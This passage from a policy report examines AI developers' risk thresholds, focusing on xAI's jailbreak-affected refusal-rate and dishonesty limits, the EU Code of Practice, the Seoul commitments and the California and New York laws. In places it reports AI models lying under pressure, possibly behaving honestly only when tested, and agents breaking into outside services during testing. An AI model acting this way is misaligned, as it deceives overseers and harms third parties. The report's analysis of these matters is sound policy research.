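| Answer rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 14 attempts | 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 35% | 84% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

At xAI's limit of 5%, then, a user has about an even chance after 14 attempts and is very likely to succeed within 60.

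The other two rates come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The input filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is text written to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. These are the published figures closest to the criterion, though xAI doesn't present them as a test of it. They cover only the filter, and the model itself would refuse some of the queries that got through. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI never specified whether the 1 in 20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The filter alone would meet the limit if jailbreaks were excluded, but its miss rate would be four times the limit if they were included.

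Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the table too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic if a model that scores 5% always answers the same 5% of questions and refuses the rest, because asking a refused question sixty times achieves nothing. It is too optimistic if a model refuses everything until someone finds a universal jailbreak. That model might score close to zero, but the person who finds the jailbreak can get an answer every time and post the method online. Attackers also learn from refusals, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. A single percentage doesn't distinguish these cases. AI Lab Watch thought xAI should red-team its safeguards instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, and should plan to detect effective jailbreaks and respond to them quickly.

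The score also depends heavily on who wrote the questions. In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries. About a week after the framework came out, according to AI Lab Watch, the model still gave a detailed response when asked plainly how to make a nerve agent. xAI later found that it had tested only the English prompts in its multilingual set, so its earlier figures were wrong.

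Results for Grok 4.6, from the summer of 2026, show how large the effect can be. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model refused 100% of the queries in the company's own sets of dangerous biology and chemistry questions. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that it refused 59.2% of 46 tasks from the biology software company LatchBio, which looked like ordinary research but hid the hazard, for example in mislabelled files. LatchBio rated Grok 4.6 the best model it had tested at refusing such tasks while still doing routine work, but the model failed to refuse about 41% of them, eight times the old limit. Some of those responses may have been useless to an attacker, but a developer could have passed or failed the 2025 criterion just by choosing between these two sets of questions.

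### From an answer to an attack

An answer is also some distance from a harm. It may be wrong, or available in a library, and the person who gets it still needs materials, equipment and skill. In the invented example from the first section, 200 people a year attempt an attack, the unguarded model would add 1.8 successful attacks, and the developer tolerates 0.1. The classifier there blocked 95% of the *uplift*. xAI's criterion requires a model to refuse more than 95% of the *queries*, which is a different thing. Suppose that the uplift depends entirely on getting certain answers, that partial help is worthless, and that each attempt independently has a 5% chance:

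| Answers needed | Attempts at each | Chance of getting them all | Added attacks per year | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.09 | Yes |
| 1 | 14 | 51% | 0.92 | No |
| 5 | 14 | 3.5% | 0.06 | Yes |
| 5 | 60 | 79% | 1.42 | No |

The answer rate is the same in every row. To use it in a sufficiency claim, a developer would also have to specify how useful the answers are, who is asking, and how many obstacles remain.

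xAI had part of this already. It measured capability with the safeguards off, and Grok 4.1 scored 61% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts average 22%. On a test of spotting mistakes in lab protocols it scored 37%, about the same as the experts. What xAI lacked was a step from such scores to an attacker's chance of success, like the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues.

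xAI worked with SecureBio, RAND and others to identify five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, theory, and laboratory methods. It used these steps to decide what to filter. It could also have reported an answer rate for each step, because an average can hide a high rate on one of them. If the queries were split equally among the steps, a model could answer nearly a quarter of the questions about one step, refuse all questions about the other four, and still pass.

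xAI's framework omits the number and skill of attackers. Nobody knows these well, as the expert estimates collected by Murray and colleagues showed, but xAI could have stated an assumption. Without one, the same 1 in 20 threshold is meant to be acceptable whether ten people or ten thousand are trying.

### Dishonesty below one in two

MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation that pressures it to lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally and compares the two responses. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model gives consistent answers when asked neutrally but contradicts them under pressure.

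This number is harder to assign to a layer than the answer rate, because it measures a tendency of the model rather than the strength of a barrier. But xAI trains its models to be honest and instructs them not to deceive, and the score measures how well that has worked, so in practice the limit is a control requirement on honesty training.

The MASK score is less closely linked to harm than the answer rate is. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a particular conclusion, which isn't closely related to whether it pursues goals of its own. AI Lab Watch's main objection is that the most dangerous kind of misaligned model would behave honestly in tests so that people would trust and deploy it. The objection looks sound, and xAI concedes the related problem that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

 

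The limit is also lenient because everything that isn't a lie counts towards passing, including evasion, refusal and having no consistent belief. AI Lab Watch gives the example of Grok 2, which lied on 63% of questions and was honest on 14%. A model could pass by dodging enough questions to cut its lies to 49%, without answering any more of them honestly.

### A model that failed

xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) on 26 August 2025, six days after the framework. It reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for this coding model, far above the limit, but xAI released the model anyway. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every query that doesn't clearly express a prohibited intent. xAI wrote that the score did not "currently pose serious concerns", since it didn't expect people to use the model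 widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

AI Lab Watch replied that the criterion had no exception for coding models or weak ones. The Information covered the story the week California's governor signed SB 53, and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, as saying that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is a little harsh, because xAI published and discussed the score, though it didn't mention the limit. xAI gave its reasons in the model card, which was published before the criticism.

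A sufficiency claim should take into account the weak capabilities and narrow use that xAI cited, and xAI may well have been right that the model was low-risk. But it had promised to meet a score, and when the model missed that score, xAI relied on its own view of the risk instead. The framework had no procedure for openly overriding the score, only a general remark that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. The argument about narrow use was also weak, since xAI acknowledged in the same model card that people could use the model for general chat.

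Later models scored near or above the 50% limit. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so it passed only with reasoning. Grok 4.1 scored 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, the standard error on each score is about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is hardly distinguishable from 50%.

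### The case for a number

xAI's criteria are useful mainly because a model could fail them. Outsiders needed only two public documents to show that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed. Nobody could do the same with OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, because no published result would contradict it. A benchmark is also easy to repeat on every new model, and developers can run it before release, when they can't yet observe any attacks. If a law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, a regulator has a definite number to enforce.

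xAI gave up some of these advantages. AI Lab Watch noted that the company didn't report whether Grok Code Fast 1 met the limit on restricted queries. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published while the limit was still in force, the company wrote that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge, without giving a rate. The 27% dishonesty rate in the same card comes from a modified version of MASK. A public limit is much less useful if the company writes the questions, changes the grading and leaves out the result.

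A limit on answers also doesn't account for the harm refusals can cause. A model that refused every question about biology would pass the test but be useless to a hospital. SpaceXAI has since written that it considers the risk from excessive refusals "equally serious" to the risk of helping attackers. The two risks may not be equal, but comparing them requires estimating the harm from each.

xAI could still have kept 1 in 20 as a control requirement, asked someone else to hold the test questions, and explained why that rate was low enough for each model.

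### The June 2026 version

xAI instead removed the numbers and improved the structure around them. In the June 2026 framework, it undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, assess the residual risk in light of its safeguards, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the result is acceptable. It borrows much of this vocabulary from the EU's Code of Practice. Benchmarks now serve as evidence, alongside expert red-teaming and an overall judgement.

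This separates the layers far better than the 2025 version did. But xAI doesn't publish the "risk tiers" and acceptance criteria it refers to, so outsiders have lost the figures they could check and still have no outcome threshold. The company has moved close to OpenAI's position. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade that summer.

In the Grok 4.6 card, published in August, SpaceXAI wrote that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the published framework contains no such figures. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test without safeguards. xAI's *RMF Draft* (February 2025) gave 15% as an example of a threshold for the same test, but it was unclear whether that applied before or after safeguards. If the current threshold is a score on this test, it must be above 67.4%, which is roughly three times the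 average for expert virologists.

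## The Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice

xAI was one of sixteen companies that promised governments in May 2024 to publish a framework in the first place. The UK and South Korea announced this promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit. It is voluntary, and its wording allows a company to use a safeguard as its threshold, as xAI later did. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary too, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with a law that carries fines. Companies that sign the Code must argue that their risks are acceptable, though they still decide for themselves what "acceptable" means.

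### Two readings of one clause

In the second commitment reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The thresholds could be limits on residual risk or levels of hazard.

If the threshold limits residual risk, the company states how much harm is too much, and its mitigations are adequate only if they bring the risk below that limit. In the first section's example, the developer tolerated 0.1 added attacks a year from a model that would add 1.8 without safeguards. "Adequately" then means specifically that the safeguards block about 94.5% of the uplift.

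If the threshold is a level of hazard, the company measures the model's hazard without safeguards and must mitigate any hazard above the threshold. Suppose the company sets the threshold at one added attack a year. The model crosses it, so the company adds a classifier that blocks half the uplift, judges this adequate, and releases a model that adds 0.9 attacks a year. The company has kept its promise, because on this reading the commitment limits the remaining risk only by requiring that the hazard be "adequately" mitigated.

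The rest of the text favours the first reading. In the fourth commitment, companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and not to develop or deploy it at all if mitigations can't achieve this. The UK government's press release summarises the promise in the same way. But *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes thresholds at which risks "(unless mitigated)" would be intolerable. This leaves out the word "adequately", so any mitigation would be enough, even a weak classifier. The omission was probably just loose paraphrase, but it shows how naturally people arrive at the second reading.

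A note at the end of the commitments makes the problem worse. It allows companies to define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, "implemented safeguards", deployment contexts or other factors. What it means to keep residual risk "below the threshold" depends on which of these a company picks:

| Threshold defined by | Example | What staying below it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.1 added attacks a year | Comparing the remaining risk with a limit |
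| Model capability | The model can significantly help a novice make a chemical weapon | Unclear, because a classifier does not change what the underlying model can do |
| Implemented safeguards | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Having the safeguard in place |

The last row is conflation, and the note permits it, so xAI's criterion of August 2025 arguably satisfied the wording of the Seoul commitments.

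"Adequately" also doesn't specify which attackers the mitigations must stop, how long they must keep working, or who judges them. The companies did agree to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. These examples could have served as rough outcome thresholds, but none of the companies Stelling and colleagues scored combined a severity with a probability.

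The same phrasing reappeared when the EU was drafting its Code. In a template to help developers follow the third draft, METR defined an unacceptable risk tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A model could therefore be in an "unacceptable" tier and still be acceptable to release if those measures were in place.

### The Code step by step

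The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale risks specific to such models. A provider is usually the developer. The Code explains how a provider can do this. Independent experts drafted it, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. The central ones form a sequence:

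| Step | What the signatory does | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Commitment 2) | Lists the risks and writes scenarios for each | Outcomes, by kind but not by amount |
| Analyse them (Commitment 3) | Tests the model, then estimates the probability and severity of harm | Capabilities, then risk |
| Set acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | Defines risk tiers and justifies their use | Capability thresholds and a sufficiency claim |
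| Decide (Measure 4.2) | Proceeds only if the risks are acceptable | Sufficiency claim |
| Add safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | Chooses safeguards that are robust enough | Mitigations |
| Add security mitigations (Commitment 6) | Names the expected thieves and protects the model against them | Mostly control requirements |

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months earlier. The Code describes each risk but doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would be unacceptable.

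In their risk analysis, signatories must estimate harm as well as test capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies typically only compare test results with capability thresholds. The Code's list of risk sources also includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, which is the term N that xAI left out. However, a signatory may give its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", which could be as hard to interpret as Anthropic's "very low".

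Signatories must also report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model at its full capability. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, therefore receives both ratings discussed in the section on Google and Meta.

### Measure 4.1

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define tiers for each risk "in terms of model capabilities". It may add risk estimates, the model's tendencies or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory can use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four compulsory risks. So for biological weapons, a limit on expected deaths could supplement capability tiers but not replace them.

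The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases the Code's measure as a promise to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That would be an outcome threshold, but the Code requires something closer to Google's Critical Capability Levels.

The signatory must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and justify how this *ensures* that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Companies' own frameworks have mostly lacked this sufficiency claim, and requiring it is the Code's best feature. A company could keep a rule like xAI's 1 in 20 only if it argued for that rate.

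This requirement is circular, however, because the glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. A signatory must therefore show that meeting its criteria guarantees acceptable risk, but the Code doesn't define "acceptable" independently of those criteria. A conscientious company will define it by stating how much harm it would tolerate, but a less conscientious one could write that its safeguards follow the state of the art and that the risk is therefore acceptable. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that counts as a justification.

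If a model fails its assessment, the signatory must add mitigations and assess it again. But if the tiers measure only capability, adding a classifier would leave the model in the same tier. The signatory therefore also needs a rule for when safeguards make a model in that tier acceptable. It could compare the residual risk with a limit, or just check that the planned safeguards work. The second option is convenient because a framework under the Code must already describe which mitigations each tier would require.

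The Code of Practice includes one good protection against this. Signatories must test their safeguards more thoroughly the more their decision depends on them, and must consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. A company that relies on one classifier to make a very dangerous model acceptable therefore has to test that classifier much more thoroughly than a company that uses one on a weak model.

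### The safety margin

The signatory applies a safety margin when it compares the risk with its criteria. The margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as a model becoming more capable after testing. It must also allow for errors in the assessment, and for safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The classifier in the invented example only just meets the limit of 0.1 added attacks a year. A signatory that wanted a margin of one half would aim for 0.05, which would require a classifier that blocks slightly over 97% of the uplift, up from 95%. The margin would be enough if the classifier turned out somewhat worse than expected, but not if attempts rose tenfold, which would bring the total to 0.5 added attacks a year.

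The example works because the limit is an amount of harm. Adding a margin to a capability tier means acting before the model reaches it, as Google does with its alert thresholds, and adding one to a refusal rate means requiring a higher rate. Both are sensible precautions, but neither shows how far the company is from causing unacceptable harm.

### Deciding, then protecting

Measure 4.2 allows signatories to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess it again. Unlike Google's deployment review for misuse, the measure covers development and internal use as well as release. Anthropic's current policy contains no equally general promise to stop when risks are unacceptable.

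The Code mostly does not prescribe specific safety mitigations. It requires them to be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and lists filters, refusal training and staged access only as examples. "Sufficiently" is as vague here as in OpenAI's framework, but the Code ties it to keeping risk acceptable under the signatory's own criteria.

The security rules are much more detailed. Signatories must first name the attackers they intend to stop. These attackers must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, among whom the Code lists senior managers, disgruntled employees and AI models. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders, and a security goal that left out staff with access to the weights in this way would be hard to reconcile with the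 Code's requirement.

An appendix then lists specific practices, including multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, email filtering and background checks. These are control requirements, but each has an objective. Email filtering, for example, is meant to reduce social engineering (attempts to trick staff into giving access). A signatory can replace a listed practice with another that achieves the same objective. This is a good way to prevent a checklist from becoming an end in itself, although the objectives concern break-ins and theft rather than the harm a thief could do.

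A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. A thief would gain little from stealing it, so the exemption makes sense for each model taken separately. But one company's careless open release can then lower the Code's requirements for everyone else, which is another form of risk creep.

### Who sets the limit

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but argues that writing the criteria down beforehand prevents them from adjusting their tolerance ahead of a release. That seems a little optimistic. A signatory must have an approved framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it can update the framework later if it gives its reasons in a changelog, and the Code sets no waiting period for updates. A revision like Anthropic's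 in May 2025, which the company disclosed and explained shortly before it mattered, would probably comply.

The Code does more to identify who within the company is responsible. Signatories must assign four roles: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the Commission published in October, explains this rule and includes a checklist for providers.

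Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem in biology, where companies use such different methods and baselines that their evaluations are hard to compare. It adds that evaluators pay less attention to special arrangements such as trusted access programmes. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms suggest that unusual kinds of access deserve scrutiny.

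There are reasons to let providers choose their own risk tolerance. The drafters could hardly have set one number for four very different risks when the estimates are so poor, and a weak number in an official document might have become every provider's target. But they could have required each provider to state how much harm it would tolerate. Providers would still have chosen the level, and the AI Office could have checked their tiers against it.

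### What the AI Office can demand

Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. For each model, they also submit a Model Report, normally by the day of release. In it, they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how they decided to go ahead, including any influence from outside evaluators. The sufficiency claim should appear in the Model Report. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. A company could therefore keep its tiers from the public, as xAI does, while disclosing them to the regulator.

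The AI Act gives the Commission further powers over all providers, whether or not they signed. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists them by article:

- Article 91: demand documents and information.
- Article 92: evaluate a model, and demand access in order to do so.
- Article 93: order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101: impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

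The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before it issues an order under Article 93, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding. This procedure could turn a vague promise about acceptable risk into an enforceable one, but it could equally produce a binding list of controls.

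### What signing proves

A signature shows only that a company has promised to follow the Code. Even full adherence does not prove that the company complies with the Act, because under the Code's first objective adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission (2025) has nevertheless told providers that they "can rely on this chapter to comply". These statements are compatible. Adherence is the route the Commission recommends and is good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still find that a provider has not met its obligations.

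Refusing to sign the Code doesn't prove a breach, because providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). GovAI adds that the Code informs how the Commission judges those methods, so a company that doesn't sign can still expect the AI Office to compare its practices with the Code.

Because adherence to the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, the AI Office can accept that a provider followed the whole procedure and still ask whether it mitigated the risk. This helps keep outcomes and controls separate. If adherence were conclusive, the regulator could not act against a provider that completed every step, even if its model were dangerous.

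### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

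On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". That month the Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay but isn't entirely clear about how serious they must be. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach but leaves "serious" open to interpretation.

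In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These are all measures, and it is natural to ask about them after a break-in, but her description did not mention how much risk the companies had decided to accept.

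Bloomberg's sources say the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened either investigation.

Any case may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The Code is clearer, because its signatories promise to manage risk throughout development. But the fines are for breaches of the Act, so this promise may not help the Commission if the experts are right.

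### Red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on things that no AI system or developer may do, whatever safeguards are in place. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five such red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and gave more examples of red lines.

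The proposals also mix the layers. One of the Beijing lines is that no AI system should act to unduly increase its power and influence. This line prohibits a behaviour, so a developer can't satisfy it by installing a monitor, because a system that seeks power while monitored still crosses it. The word "unduly" leaves unclear which conduct is prohibited, not how good a safeguard must be.

By contrast, the Global Call's examples include a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them. This is a precaution, since a system could do great damage before anyone shut it down, or might never do any harm even if nobody could. The ban may still be wise, because being able to shut a system down helps against many unforeseen dangers, but complying with it would not show that the risk was acceptable.

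Another Beijing line is that no AI system should be *able* to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. As with the Seoul clause, it is unclear whether this refers to the model without its safeguards or to the released product. On the first reading, a model at OpenAI's Critical level has probably crossed the line already. On the second, a good enough classifier keeps the model from crossing it, and somebody has to decide how good the classifier must be.

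Red lines appeal mainly because they omit the qualifier "unless adequately mitigated". An absolute ban on an outcome is also easy to explain and leaves a company less room to redefine success. But no developer can prove that a capable model has zero chance of causing a banned outcome. A regulator applying such a ban before a release would therefore have to decide what probability of that outcome is low enough.

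## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

The EU's Code requires a company to argue that its risks are acceptable. California's SB 53 requires less, although it defines a catastrophe more precisely than most companies do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, report certain incidents and avoid misleading people. New York's legislature first passed a bill that also banned releasing a model that was too dangerous, then replaced it with a law much like California's.

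### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

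- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's carelessly released model, which Google's framework partly allows. But the words "single incident" allow another kind of risk creep. If a model helped 30 separate groups kill 40 people each, 1,200 people would die, though no single attack would reach the legal threshold.

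SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has most of the elements of an outcome threshold. It specifies a severity without naming a safeguard, but the word "material" doesn't specify a probability. More importantly, SB 53 doesn't prohibit a developer from creating a catastrophic risk. The definition determines what the developer's framework must cover and which incidents the developer must report.

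The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting its activities to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. This applies even if the developer has fully followed its framework, so the outcome matters independently of compliance.

### Who sets the thresholds

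The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. Several concern procedure, such as updating the framework, using outside assessors, responding to incidents and incorporating industry standards. Others cover the security of model weights and the risks from using models inside the company.

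Three of the ten roughly match the layers this report distinguishes. First, the company must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These are capability thresholds, and the company sets them without needing anyone's approval. Second, it must describe how it applies mitigations based on those assessments. Third, it must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. A sufficiency claim would belong in this last item, but the statute doesn't define adequacy or require the company to find its mitigations adequate before it proceeds.

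The company can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. The wording appears to let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and justify the change a few weeks later.

For each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also send non-public summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

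### What counts as a violation

A large developer can violate SB 53 in four ways. It can fail to publish or send a required document, make a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fail to report a critical safety incident, or fail to comply with its own framework. False or misleading statements are exempt if they were made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company covered, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of the same size is at least 3%.

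The fourth violation gives developers a reason to promise less, as the invented example from the first section shows. Two developers have the same model, which would add 1.8 attacks a year without safeguards. The first developer's framework promises a classifier that blocks 95% of the uplift, but the classifier blocks only 94%, so the model adds about 0.11 attacks a year. The second developer promises to block 50% and does so, and its model adds 0.9. Only the first developer has broken the law, though the second's model adds about eight times as many attacks.

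This gives companies a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, six months after the law took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but a company worried about penalties would have been tempted to do the same. But the law also gives some force to promises that companies used to break without legal penalty. If xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 after January 2026, with a dishonesty score far above its published limit, California would have had a fairly simple case against it.

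The duty to report incidents is tied more closely to outcomes but covers few of them. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A fourth kind of incident requires no physical harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it could qualify only as this fourth kind, and lawyers could dispute whether it met each condition.

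### New York's two versions

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm means at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

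Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with a new one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

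| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Limit on the risk itself | None | No deployment at unreasonable risk | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

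The ban in the bill's first version was close to an outcome threshold, like "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework, because a developer couldn't have satisfied it just by following its own plan. But the bill didn't define "unreasonable" risk. It also required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk, and to write a protocol describing protections that would "appropriately reduce" it if they worked. In that protocol, developers would have had to claim, at least roughly, that the protections were sufficient.

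The amended law removes all of this. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, its four violations and its ten subjects, though a company must describe "in detail" how it handles those subjects. The Attorney General can still seek penalties, but the amended article no longer mentions injunctions, which could have stopped a release.

New York did add a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The office can write rules to implement the law and can consider requiring further reports or publications, so it could ask companies to publish how much risk they accept. But the law gives it no express power to set a limit on that risk.

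The first version also had a broader definition of incidents, which would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in fits that definition much better than those in either current law. However, the ban on unreasonable risk might not have applied to the break-in, because the bill's definition of deployment excluded evaluating a model.

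### Why the legislators chose disclosure

Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, was more ambitious than SB 53. It would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a policy, and SB 53 drew on their work.

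The legislature gave its reasons for SB 53 in the findings at the start of the law. It found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. It also found that the government needed timely information about capabilities and incidents, and that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This approach is reasonable for a state that doesn't know what level of risk to allow or how to measure it. The legislature also acknowledged that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the operative part of the statute creates no general duty of care.

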